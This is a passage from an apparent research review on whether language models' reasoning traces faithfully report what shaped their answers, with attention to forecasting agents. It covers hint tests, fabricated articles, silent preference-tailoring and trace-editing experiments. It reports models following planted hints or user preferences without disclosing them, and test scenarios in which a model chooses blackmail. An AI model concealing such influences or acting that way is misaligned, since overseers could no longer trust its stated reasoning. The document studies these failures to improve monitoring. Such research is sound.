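Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the token counts, which they call trajectory amplification. Suppose an agent notes at step 4 that a data file uses commas as decimal points. If someone deletes the note, the agent may open the file again at step 9. The result of that extra call enters the agent's history and may lead to a different repair, a new error and further calls. Deletion can also shorten a run, for example by removing a plan for extra checks. If each deletion had only a 5% chance of changing the next action, a 30-step run would have a 21% chance of going exactly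 as before (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

They demonstrated one step in this sequence by hiding an error message that the agent had already seen. The agent ran the command again and got the same error in all nine trials. When the message was visible, it went straight to editing the file in all nine. The hidden text was a tool result, not reasoning, but a forecasting agent that loses a note about its last search could likewise repeat the search. A change in its score would then reflect different evidence as well as different reasoning.

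To limit such knock-on effects, Wang and colleagues also restarted the agent from a fixed point in an office task. It scored 0.872 both with all its past reasoning and with only the latest piece. Its score fell to 0.760 when they deleted only the latest piece and to 0.675 when they deleted all its reasoning. In another test from a fixed office state, the agent scored 0.815 with all its reasoning deleted, so the exact figures are unreliable. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, deleting its reasoning left its score at 0.759, but it then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning.

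### Does reasoning matter most when steps depend on one another?

By the serial-computation argument, reasoning should help more on tasks where later steps depend on earlier ones, and several results fit. Thoughts added 26 points in ALFWorld and 10 in shopping, where an agent has to follow a plan, but only about two on Wikipedia questions. Writing an analysis first nearly doubled the success rate of a single call on ARC puzzles, where the model must find a rule before it can apply it. Without reasoning, Gemini lost more of its coordination score than of its base score. In the simulated home, thinking helped planning.

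Other results conflict with the idea that reasoning helps more when steps depend on earlier ones. Thinking made performance worse on a navigation task, where each move depends on where the last one ended. Thoughts improved accuracy by only 1.7 points on questions that need several Wikipedia pages, which also have dependent steps. Without reasoning, Gemma lost as much base progress as coordination in ALEM. This is a weak counterexample because base progress also requires long sequences, such as making one tool to get the material for another.

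The results better fit a narrower hypothesis, that reasoning matters when a later step needs something that is recorded nowhere else. After each move, a new camera image shows a navigating agent where it is. Wikipedia passages stay in the context after an agent reads them. But a plan for a household task may exist only in the agent's thoughts. The office experiment supports this hypothesis directly, since past reasoning stopped affecting the score once its output was saved to disk. The other tasks provide weaker evidence because the hypothesis is partly based on their results.

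By this account, the small losses in forecasting are typical of agents that collect evidence and then judge it, because they still have the evidence after their reasoning is removed. Murphy's memory test is consistent with this, since the agent's notes could substitute for its history.

### What else changes when reasoning is switched off

Removing reasoning also removes computation. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that their scratchpad might have helped by giving the model more tokens to work with, by giving it a private place to think, or both. When they reduced the explorers from five to two, their system's best score was only 52.75%, so removing other computation hurt performance about as much as removing the scratchpad. A fairer test would use the saved computation for something else, such as more attempts. In forecasting, a forced answer takes far less computation than a reasoned one, so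 a fair test might compare one reasoned forecast with a system that uses dozens of quick ones.

The required output format can also exaggerate the effect of removing reasoning. In the single-call ARC test, the version without reasoning had to put its answer straight into a fixed data format, with no room for even a short remark. A model that could answer in ordinary prose might have worked out part of the rule anyway. The selective deletion method used by Wang and colleagues leaves a marker in place of each missing paragraph, and these visible gaps may themselves affect what the agent does next.

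As with the forced-answer experiment, a model's training can make reasoning look more or less valuable than it is. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to infer a hidden structure from the prompt. Restricting Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking often hurt performance, but switching off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking sometimes improved it a great deal.

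Those two tests were not equivalent, because Google's interface let the researchers turn Flash's thinking off completely but only reduce Pro's to 128 tokens. Tessera and colleagues faced a similar limit with Gemini 3.1 Pro and used the lowest setting available. The Gemini 2.5 Pro runs by Peng and colleagues may also have compared more thinking with less, rather than with none. An experiment that only shortens reasoning can miss much of its value if most of the benefit comes from the first hundred tokens.

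A model may reason in its visible answer even when its thinking mode is off. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) tests for this in three sizes of Qwen3 and in DeepSeek V4 Flash by examining what the models write before their answers to yes-or-no, multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Researchers who compare forecasts with and without reasoning need to make the same check.

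## Tests that change the prompt and check whether the reasoning reports it

To test whether a model's reasoning reports what changed its answer, researchers ask a question twice, once as written and once with a piece of information added or removed. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions that information. Removing the reasoning can't show this, because it measures only how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

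Suppose an agent gives a 30% chance of an interest-rate cut, but 60% when the prompt adds that a well-known economist expects one. The agent passes the test if its reasoning trace cites the economist as a reason, and fails if the trace discusses only inflation. If the forecast stays at 30%, researchers exclude the question because there is no influence to report. They usually report an acknowledgement rate, which is the share of changed answers whose traces acknowledge the added information.

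### Hints planted in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted hints in prompts, such as an answer credited to an expert, and found that models often followed the hints but their reasoning rarely mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

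*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The table shows how often traces acknowledged the five text hints, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Hint | What the prompt told the model | Answers that moved | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
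| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

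The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the two judges used different criteria.

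Some of the moved answers probably had nothing to do with the hint. Any change to a prompt can change a close decision, and in those cases the trace has no influence from the hint to report. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options to put the target first, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It moved 186 of 5,976 answers, or 3%. If chance moved as many answers under the consistency hint, it would account for more than a quarter of those 650 cases, and the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50%. The correction matters much less for the unethical hint, which moved 54% of answers.

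All these hints were wrong, but most of what influences a forecast is ordinary evidence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may mention a hint because the hint looks suspicious or conflicts with the model's reasoning, so how often it acknowledges misleading hints could be a poor guide to how often it mentions a sound base rate or a market price.

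### What counts as a mention

The share of traces found to acknowledge the hint depends heavily on how they are classified. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three AI models reviewed the traces that matched no pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged every trace, the rate was 69.7%.

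The classifiers disagreed most about the professor hint. The patterns and panel together classified 97.3% of traces as acknowledging it, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% that way. In 883 cases only the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement, and in two only Claude did. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. The pattern list counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor, but Claude rejects it because the trace presents the professor's view as incidental.

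Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one is more useful to someone who wants to know what produced a forecast. The model chose a different option when the prompt didn't mention the professor, so unless the change was a coincidence, its claim to have reached B independently is misleading. The looser reading measures only whether a reader could learn from the trace that the model had seen the professor's opinion.

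The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third with the same change. A difference between two published rates may therefore be due entirely to the classifiers.

None of these three classifiers was compared with human judgments. Zaman and Srivastava did check the model that judged mentions in their own experiments, using 100 traces they labelled by hand. Its answers matched their labels on 80% of the traces. Their figures imply that about 16 traces acknowledged the hint and that the judge found only five of them. It also flagged nine traces that didn't acknowledge the hint. Always answering "no mention" would have matched the labels on 84% of the traces. GPT-4o wrongly flagged fewer traces but missed about as many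 real acknowledgements.

### Thinking text and final answers

Many users of a forecasting agent see only its rationale, the explanation that comes with the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses in which the model followed a hint and searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for hint-related words.

| | Final answer contains a hint word | Final answer doesn't |
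|---|---|---|
| **Thinking text contains a hint word** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking text doesn't** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, the thinking text referred to the hint but the final answer did not. This share varied a lot between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used a hint word in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 final answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its final answer in only 19.6% of cases.

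Young proposes that training causes the gap. If developers reward only correct final answers, a model may learn to leave a suspicious-looking source out of the visible text while still using it in the thinking text. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short reply has little room to discuss sources. Forecasting prompts that ask for a rationale might produce a smaller gap.

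The word lists also overstate how often the thinking text acknowledges a hint. They include "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", so a chemistry trace that calls an option "consistent with the data" counts as acknowledging the consistency hint. Thinking texts are much longer than answers, so they contain more of these accidental matches. The lists also miss paraphrases. The figures are therefore better evidence that thinking texts and answers differ than of how often either one acknowledges an influence.

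### Removing one news article at a time

Sarfati and colleagues adapted the test to forecasting by changing the news articles in the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B. For each of 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and ran the model three times on every version of the prompt, including the original. They measured each article's influence as the change in the average stated probability when it was removed.

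To measure how much the reasoning changed, they compared the wording of the traces. Their similarity score averages two numbers, one for overlap between the characters in sequence and one for overlap between the words. The word score is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of different words that appear in both traces ÷ number of different words that appear in either

Even without any change to the prompt, two runs produce different text. The researchers therefore subtracted the similarity between original and changed traces from the similarity among the original traces:

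change in reasoning = similarity(original, original) − similarity(original, article removed)

A positive result means removing the article changed the wording more than rerunning the model would. If the original traces have an average similarity of 0.50 with each other and 0.44 with the traces written without the article, the result is 0.06.

Across 1,303 removals, changes in the forecast correlated only weakly with changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it usually varies. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence. The outputs of probes on the model's internal activations also shifted in many of these 107 cases.

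### Is text similarity a fair measure?

Word overlap is a crude way to compare arguments. Suppose a trace uses 300 different words, and removing an article deletes one sentence containing ten words that appear nowhere else. The overlap between the two traces would still be 290/300, or 97%, even if that sentence gave the main reason for the forecast. Two runs on an identical prompt could easily share only half their words, so ordinary variation between runs would hide the lost sentence. Overlap can also fall when the argument stays the same, because a trace can word it differently. Removing an article also renumbers the remaining ones, which changes any citation by number.

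The 23% therefore isn't the share of influential articles that the model concealed. If removing articles had no effect on the wording, about half the cases would fall below zero by chance and count as showing no change. The figure is only 23%, which suggests that most influential removals did affect the text. But the other 77% can't be counted as disclosures, because a trace's wording can change without the trace citing the article that mattered.

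Articles can also overlap. If two of them report the same poll, the model can still see the poll after one is removed. It may become slightly less confident but write the same argument, and that argument could accurately describe its reasoning in both cases. A better check would be whether the original trace cited the removed article as a reason. The researchers recorded citations by name or title, but the 23% comes from the similarity score.

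The measure of influence is also noisy, because it uses only three runs per prompt. If a model's stated probability has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of *s*√(2/3). With *s* at 6.5 percentage points, the standard error is 5.3 points, and about 35% of removals would move the forecast by more than five points even if no article mattered. The observed share was also 35% (460 of 1,303). An unknown number of the 460 movements may therefore be due to chance, with no influence for the trace to report, though this doesn't show that the articles had no influence. Chance movements would also weaken the correlation.

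The test could also miss real influence, because it tracks only the model's stated confidence in whichever answer it gives. If removing an article changed the answer from one stadium to another, both at 60% confidence, the measured influence would be zero.

### Inserting a fabricated article

In their other test, Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet also judged whether each trace cited the article and whether the trace accepted, weighed or rejected it. The table groups the questions by whether the forecast followed the article.

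| | At least one trace cites the fake article | No trace cites it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast follows it** | 397 (81.2%) | 12 (2.5%) |
| **Forecast resists it** | 72 (14.7%) | 8 (1.6%) |

The fake article easily misled the model, but the model's reasoning usually cited it. Counting a question as disclosed when any of its three traces cites the article slightly overstates how often a single trace does. Of 1,227 individual responses to questions on which the forecast followed the fake article, 46 (3.8%) didn't cite it. That is still a much lower rate of omission than for hints in exam questions.

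A likely reason is that the prompt presents news articles as evidence to discuss, and forecasts normally cite their sources. A model has no similar reason to discuss answer tags in the prompt. A trace that cites the fake article can still misreport its weight. For example, it could list the article among five equally important sources when the article caused most of the change in the forecast.

The reasoning was silent on 2.9% of the questions where the forecast followed the fake article, compared with 23% of the influential removals. This difference has to come from the articles and the scoring rather than from whether evidence was added or removed, because adding an article to a prompt and removing it again involve the same two prompts. The fake articles were meant to pull the forecast in a particular direction, while many of the real ones probably repeated each other or contained little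 of use. An AI judge looked for citations of the fake articles, while a formula compared wording after the removals. Sarfati and colleagues warn that the two rates have different denominators and aren't directly comparable.

Scoring both tests for citations would make them comparable. The researchers could find the real articles in the original prompts whose removal reliably changes the forecast over many runs, then have the same judge check whether the original traces cite those articles as reasons.

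### Information that arrives through a tool

The Eternis model received its articles in the prompt, but most forecasting agents search for them, and the results arrive in a separate message labeled as tool output. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference affects what a model discloses. Their test, FACE-Eval, gives the model a question and some information about the user's preferences. For example, the question might be about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the information might indicate that the user is liberal or conservative.

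The model is given the preference either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which it has to infer the preference. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers tested 15 models with public weights on 5,000 combinations of question, preference, source and form of delivery.

Their standard for disclosure is stricter than a mention. The trace has to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They report how often answers follow the preference and how often the traces behind those answers state the intention, then combine the two:

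silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace states the intention)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the intention appears in the traces for 30 of those 50, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20%.

All 15 models stated the intention less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tools. Every model also disclosed less with raw material than with summaries. A gap of 13 to 14 points remained after the researchers adjusted for how clear the models found each text, so the difficulty of the raw material doesn't fully explain the difference.

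Part of the silent adoption may be coincidence. Each scenario came with information pointing both ways, so an answer that leaned to one side regardless of the user's preference would still match it half the time. Gema and colleagues limited this by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information, but an answer can lean one way without being firm. If material from tools influences answers less than text in the user's message, more of the matches in the tool cases will be coincidences, and their traces will be correct not to mention tailoring. Answers did match least often (43%) for raw material from a tool and most often (58%) for summaries in the user's message. Comparing answers to the same question under opposite preferences would show how much of the gap this explains.

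Instructions didn't reliably fix the problem. Telling models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption increased for user messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. More reasoning reduced silent adoption in both GPT-OSS models, mostly because more traces stated the intention, but it made little difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro. A longer trace also gives the judge more text in which to find such a statement.

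For forecasting agents, these results apply most directly to information that shouldn't affect the forecast. An agent that reads a user's notes before estimating an election result might shade its number towards the candidate the user favours, and it may be less likely to mention this in its reasoning if the notes came through a tool. The results are less informative about news articles, because an agent is supposed to use them and has no reason to describe doing so as tailoring. The researchers also wrote one tool call and its result into the conversation in advance, and an agent that decided for itself to look for a document might discuss it more.

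### Is an unmentioned hint a sign of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating these omissions as proof that a trace is unfaithful. They distinguish incomplete traces from false ones, and a trace that omits a hint may only be incomplete. They accept that models often omit hints. In their own tests with three small models, at least 80% of the traces that accompanied a changed answer didn't acknowledge the hint.

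Part of their evidence comes from repeated sampling. If the hint shapes every response but only some traces have room to mention it, writing more traces should eventually produce a mention. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the *n* whose answers followed the hint. If *c* of these acknowledge it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces does so is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

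where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With a professor's suggestion as the hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16, though the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With answer tags or black squares marking the suggested option, most curves hardly rose.

The formula rises with *k* whenever a model occasionally acknowledges a hint, whatever the reason. If 4 of 40 traces mention the hint, a single trace has a 10% chance of doing so, but faithful@16 is 88%. Zaman and Srivastava respond that occasional, random faithfulness would make the curves rise for every kind of hint, and that they rose sharply only for the professor hint. But on one set of questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor hint in 17% of single traces and the answer tags in 0.4%. At those rates, sixteen independent attempts would yield at least one acknowledgement 95% and 7%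 of the time, so random acknowledgement would also produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one.

Errors by the AI judge could add to the rise. In the hand-labelled sample, the judge wrongly marked an acknowledgement in 11% of traces that had none. If such errors were independent, a set of 16 traces with no acknowledgement would produce at least one false one 84% of the time. The low curve for answer tags shows that errors weren't this common for every hint, but a trace that names the professor without giving the suggestion any weight is easy to misjudge.

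Repeated sampling has a practical use in forecasting because many systems already run the model several times and average the results. Someone who reads all the traces is more likely to learn of an influence than someone who reads one. But most users will see only one trace or a summary, so the relevant measure for them is how often a single trace reports the influence.

Mediation analysis gives stronger support for the objection. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that the model had written with the hint present but that never mentioned it, and combined them with the original prompt. When the hint was the professor's suggestion, these traces alone made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models, so some of the hint's influence followed the mediated path, through the written reasoning. The direct path usually had the larger effect for answer tags, and the mediated path usually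 did for black squares.

A defender of the hint tests can accept all of this. A trace can pass the hint's influence on to the answer without mentioning the hint, and a reader then can't learn from the trace that the hint mattered. Suppose an agent sees a rumour of a rate cut, writes three paragraphs about weak hiring and raises its forecast of a cut to 60%. Those paragraphs may have caused the increase, but a reader who knows the rumour is false would see no reason in them to discount the forecast.

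With answer tags in the prompt, Qwen-3-32B, one of the larger models, wrote traces that made the hinted answer less likely when the researchers combined them with the original prompt. Its answers still followed the tags. These traces are harder to call incomplete, because their effect on the answer opposed the tags' direct effect.

Zaman and Srivastava argue only that a trace's failure to mention the hint doesn't prove it unfaithful. That seems right, so a hint test has to examine what such a trace says as well as what it omits. In some of their own examples, traces introduced false statements after the hint was added, and one reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which made the hinted answer seem to fit.

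## Tests that edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes

These tests keep the prompt fixed, edit the reasoning, and measure whether the answer changes. Hint tests instead change the prompt and examine what the reasoning mentions. Suppose an agent writes about falling inflation and then gives a 40% chance of an interest-rate cut. A researcher can delete the sentence about inflation and ask for the forecast again. If the forecast changes by more than it would between two ordinary runs, the model was using that sentence. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored the sentence, but there are other explanations, which some recent papers dismiss too quickly.

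### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced four tests of this kind. "Early answering" cuts the trace short and makes the model answer from what is left. "Adding mistakes" replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model continue from there. A filler test replaces the whole trace with dots to check whether extra computation alone improves the answer. Paraphrasing rewords the trace to check whether the original wording carries useful information beyond its meaning.

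To test a hypothetical four-sentence forecasting trace with early answering, a researcher could cut the trace after each sentence and ask the model for a probability.

| Last sentence kept | Forecast | Distance from final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 2 points |
| The bank cut rates at two of its last eight meetings, or 25% | 27% | 13 points |
| Inflation has fallen to 2.1%, close to the target | 52% | 12 points |
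| The governor said last week that the bank could wait | 41% | 1 point |
| So the chance of a cut is about 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The base rate lowered the forecast by 11 points, the inflation figure raised it by 25 and the governor's remark lowered it by 11. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the forecast with no reasoning is only two points from the final one, and deleting the whole trace would make it look useless. The last row is not very informative, because a model that has just written "about 40%" only has to copy the number.

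To add a mistake, the researcher could change the first sentence to "six of its last eight meetings, or 75%" and let the model write the rest. A final forecast of 60% would suggest that the model relied on the base rate. This version needs more runs than early answering, because the model writes new text each time.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Their score for early answering is roughly the average share of shortened traces that led to a different answer from the full trace. They scored added mistakes in a similar way.

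| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Reasoning changed many answers to the logic questions but barely affected accuracy, much as in the forced-answer experiment on forecasting questions.

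Filler dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. Zaman and Srivastava also use filler to test faithfulness. They count a trace as faithful if replacing it with a single "..." changes the answer. For a forecaster, this is almost the same as forcing it to answer without reasoning.

Reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight question sets. Lanham and colleagues describe the smaller model's reasoning as more faithful, but the larger model may have needed reasoning less. They acknowledge that they had no independent way of knowing how the models reached their answers.

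### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of a reasoning trace at a time. Their necessity score is the share of deletions that change the answer. Their sufficiency score is the share of sentences that lead the model to its original answer when given alone with the question. They multiply necessity by (1 − sufficiency), so a trace scores highest if deleting any sentence changes the answer and no single sentence is enough to produce it.

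| Model | Questions | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 486 medical exam questions | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Is a film review positive or negative? | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | School mathematics | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | School mathematics | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | Is a film review positive or negative? | 88.3% | 1.6% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, meaning steps that don't affect the answer, except those trained to reason with reinforcement learning. One medical trace includes the step that a high count of a certain blood cell suggests an embolism or an allergy. Deleting such a step almost never changed Claude's answer. But the prompt still contained the full question, so the model could reread the patient's details and make the same inference again. Likewise, if a sentence about a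 poll is deleted from a forecasting model's reasoning, the model can reread the news article that reported the poll.

Redundancy within the trace has the same effect. If two polls each support a forecast of 70%, deleting the sentence about either one may change nothing, even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a trace with *k* independent routes to the answer should have a necessity of at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply an implausible 1,000 routes or more. But that bound implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000, and two independent routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero.

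A reasoning trace can improve accuracy even when the answer rarely depends on any single sentence. Writing out reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on school mathematics by 55 percentage points, yet deleting one sentence changed only 3.6% of its answers.

The high scores are also doubtful. When o4-mini was given only one sentence of its reasoning on a question with two possible answers, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time, while guessing would match about half the time. The scoring program may have counted many empty or unreadable responses as changed answers. On a news-classification task, fixing this kind of error in the program that extracted the answers cut Claude's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's thinking, so the deleted sentences came from its visible explanation, not its reasoning trace.

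A smaller experiment by Basu and Chakraborty is more relevant to forecasting. They wrote reviews with either one clue or several conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models with low necessity scores on other tasks, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed 3–18% of answers when there was one clue and 28–35% when the clues conflicted. Forecasting questions often have evidence on both sides, so each sentence of the reasoning may matter more there than on medical exams.

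### Measuring lost confidence

An edit can weaken a model's confidence without changing its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The calculation starts with the model's margin in favour of the correct answer:

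*LD* = (logit of the correct answer − highest logit of any other answer) / *S*

*S* is the typical spread of the model's logits. The researchers calculate *LD* for the original trace and for a corrupted one, then take the percentage lost:

NLDD = 100 × (*LD*(original) − *LD*(corrupted)) / |*LD*(original)|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A score near 0 means the error had little effect, and a negative score means the error made the model more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues include *S* to make different models comparable, but *S* is constant for each model, so it cancels out of the second formula.

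The experiments covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 100 examples per task. In the mathematics problems, for example, one edit changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". On these problems, NLDD was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1, and 61.5 for Gemma 2. On logic puzzles about made-up creatures, it was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder and 20.6 for Llama. Gemma scored −52.5 on the puzzles, although it answered 99% of them correctly.

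Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma's written reasoning was an after-the-fact rationalisation that interfered with an answer it had already computed. But they also deleted everything after the corrupted step, so Gemma may have become more confident because the trace was shorter. A control that shortened the trace without adding an error would distinguish between these explanations.

The paper claims that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through a trace, at a "reasoning horizon", and that later steps contribute little or do harm. The detailed results only partly fit this claim. On the logic puzzles, influence peaked at the last of 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there were no later steps on which to test it. On a bracket-matching task with 12 steps, the peak came at step 11 for both models. The deletions also make any decline in influence hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues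 acknowledge, a late error might have little effect because the model ignores late steps or because earlier steps had already settled the answer.

NLDD also exaggerates small changes to forecasts near 50%. If a model answers "yes" or "no", the difference between the two answers' logits is the log-odds of its forecast. When an edit lowers a forecast from 80% to 60%, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41 and NLDD is 71. A much smaller change, from 52% to 45%, gives an NLDD of about 350 because NLDD divides by the original log-odds, which were only 0.08. The plain change in log-odds would be a better measure for a forecaster.

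### Recovering from a planted error

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of a GPT-4o agent's first reasoning step, then let the agent write the remaining steps and a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the similarity of the old and new answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the similarity, and a nearly unchanged answer counts as a violation.

| Questions | Average faithfulness score | Violations |
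|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 0.329 | 20% |

The paper describes its sample as 500 queries in one place and 30 audits in another. The three violation rates (92%, 96% and 20%) can't come from 30 audits split into three groups, because they would require at least 40 in total.

In one case, Khanzadeh made the agent start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change, and its final answer barely changed (the similarity was 0.97). Khanzadeh calls such reasoning theatre, but also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If the agent writes that the premise is wrong and explains why, the trace shows how it reached its answer, but the Ariadne score still counts this as a violation.

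Models trained to reason at length often recover from edits to their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the traces of nine such models at five points, using seven kinds of edit, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models then continued eight times from each edited trace. In most conditions, they nearly always reached the correct answer, though early edits did more damage and smaller models recovered less well. Every model had already solved all the problems, which made recovery easier.

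Recovering from the edits took extra reasoning, and some edits more than tripled the length of the trace. The models often wrote "wait" or "let me check" before they corrected an error. If a model has to write that much more to return to the same answer, its written reasoning affects its computation. Researchers could detect this effect by measuring the length and content of the new text as well as the final answer.

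Paraphrasing reduced accuracy, unlike in the 2023 test. Von Recum and colleagues found that the paraphrased traces contained fewer expressions of doubt and that the models then checked their work less. This is a simpler explanation than a code hidden in the wording, which the original logic of the paraphrase test would suggest. A changed answer is therefore ambiguous too, because rewording can alter how a model continues as well as what information it has.

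### Edits that the model would not have written

A model may also ignore an inserted sentence because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared artificial edits with text the model produced itself, using test scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from another of the same model's traces. For comparison, they had the model continue from the same point many times and selected continuations that expressed the intended idea.

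The artificial edits had effects clustered near zero, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated the behaviour. The model's own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, so their naturalness may not explain the whole difference. The gap was smaller in the text right next to the edit. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan 64.7% of the time, close to the 67.4% for its own sentences. The model often reacted to a handwritten sentence but later returned to its original plan.

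Deleted ideas can also reappear. If a researcher deletes the sentence giving a 25% base rate, a forecaster may state it again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Planning statements were harder to remove and had larger effects. With simple deletion, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

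Another experiment used traces that a model had written after seeing a professor's wrong suggestion but that never mentioned the professor. As more of each trace was added to a prompt without the suggestion, the chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. Deleting one sentence at a time would miss much of this influence because it is spread across the trace. A rumour could shift a forecast in the same way, through many small choices about which evidence to mention.

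### When the edit changes how the model works

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, argue that editing a trace can change how much the model relies on it. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to add pairs of three-digit numbers, which it might be able to do without writing anything. A typical trace for 111 + 435 adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed one number in the trace, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541 next.

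The model followed the edited number 39.3% of the time across the steps tested. Even at the end, when it just had to copy the total from its reasoning, it copied an altered total only about half the time. In the other cases, it gave the original answer, so the edited text can't have been its only source.

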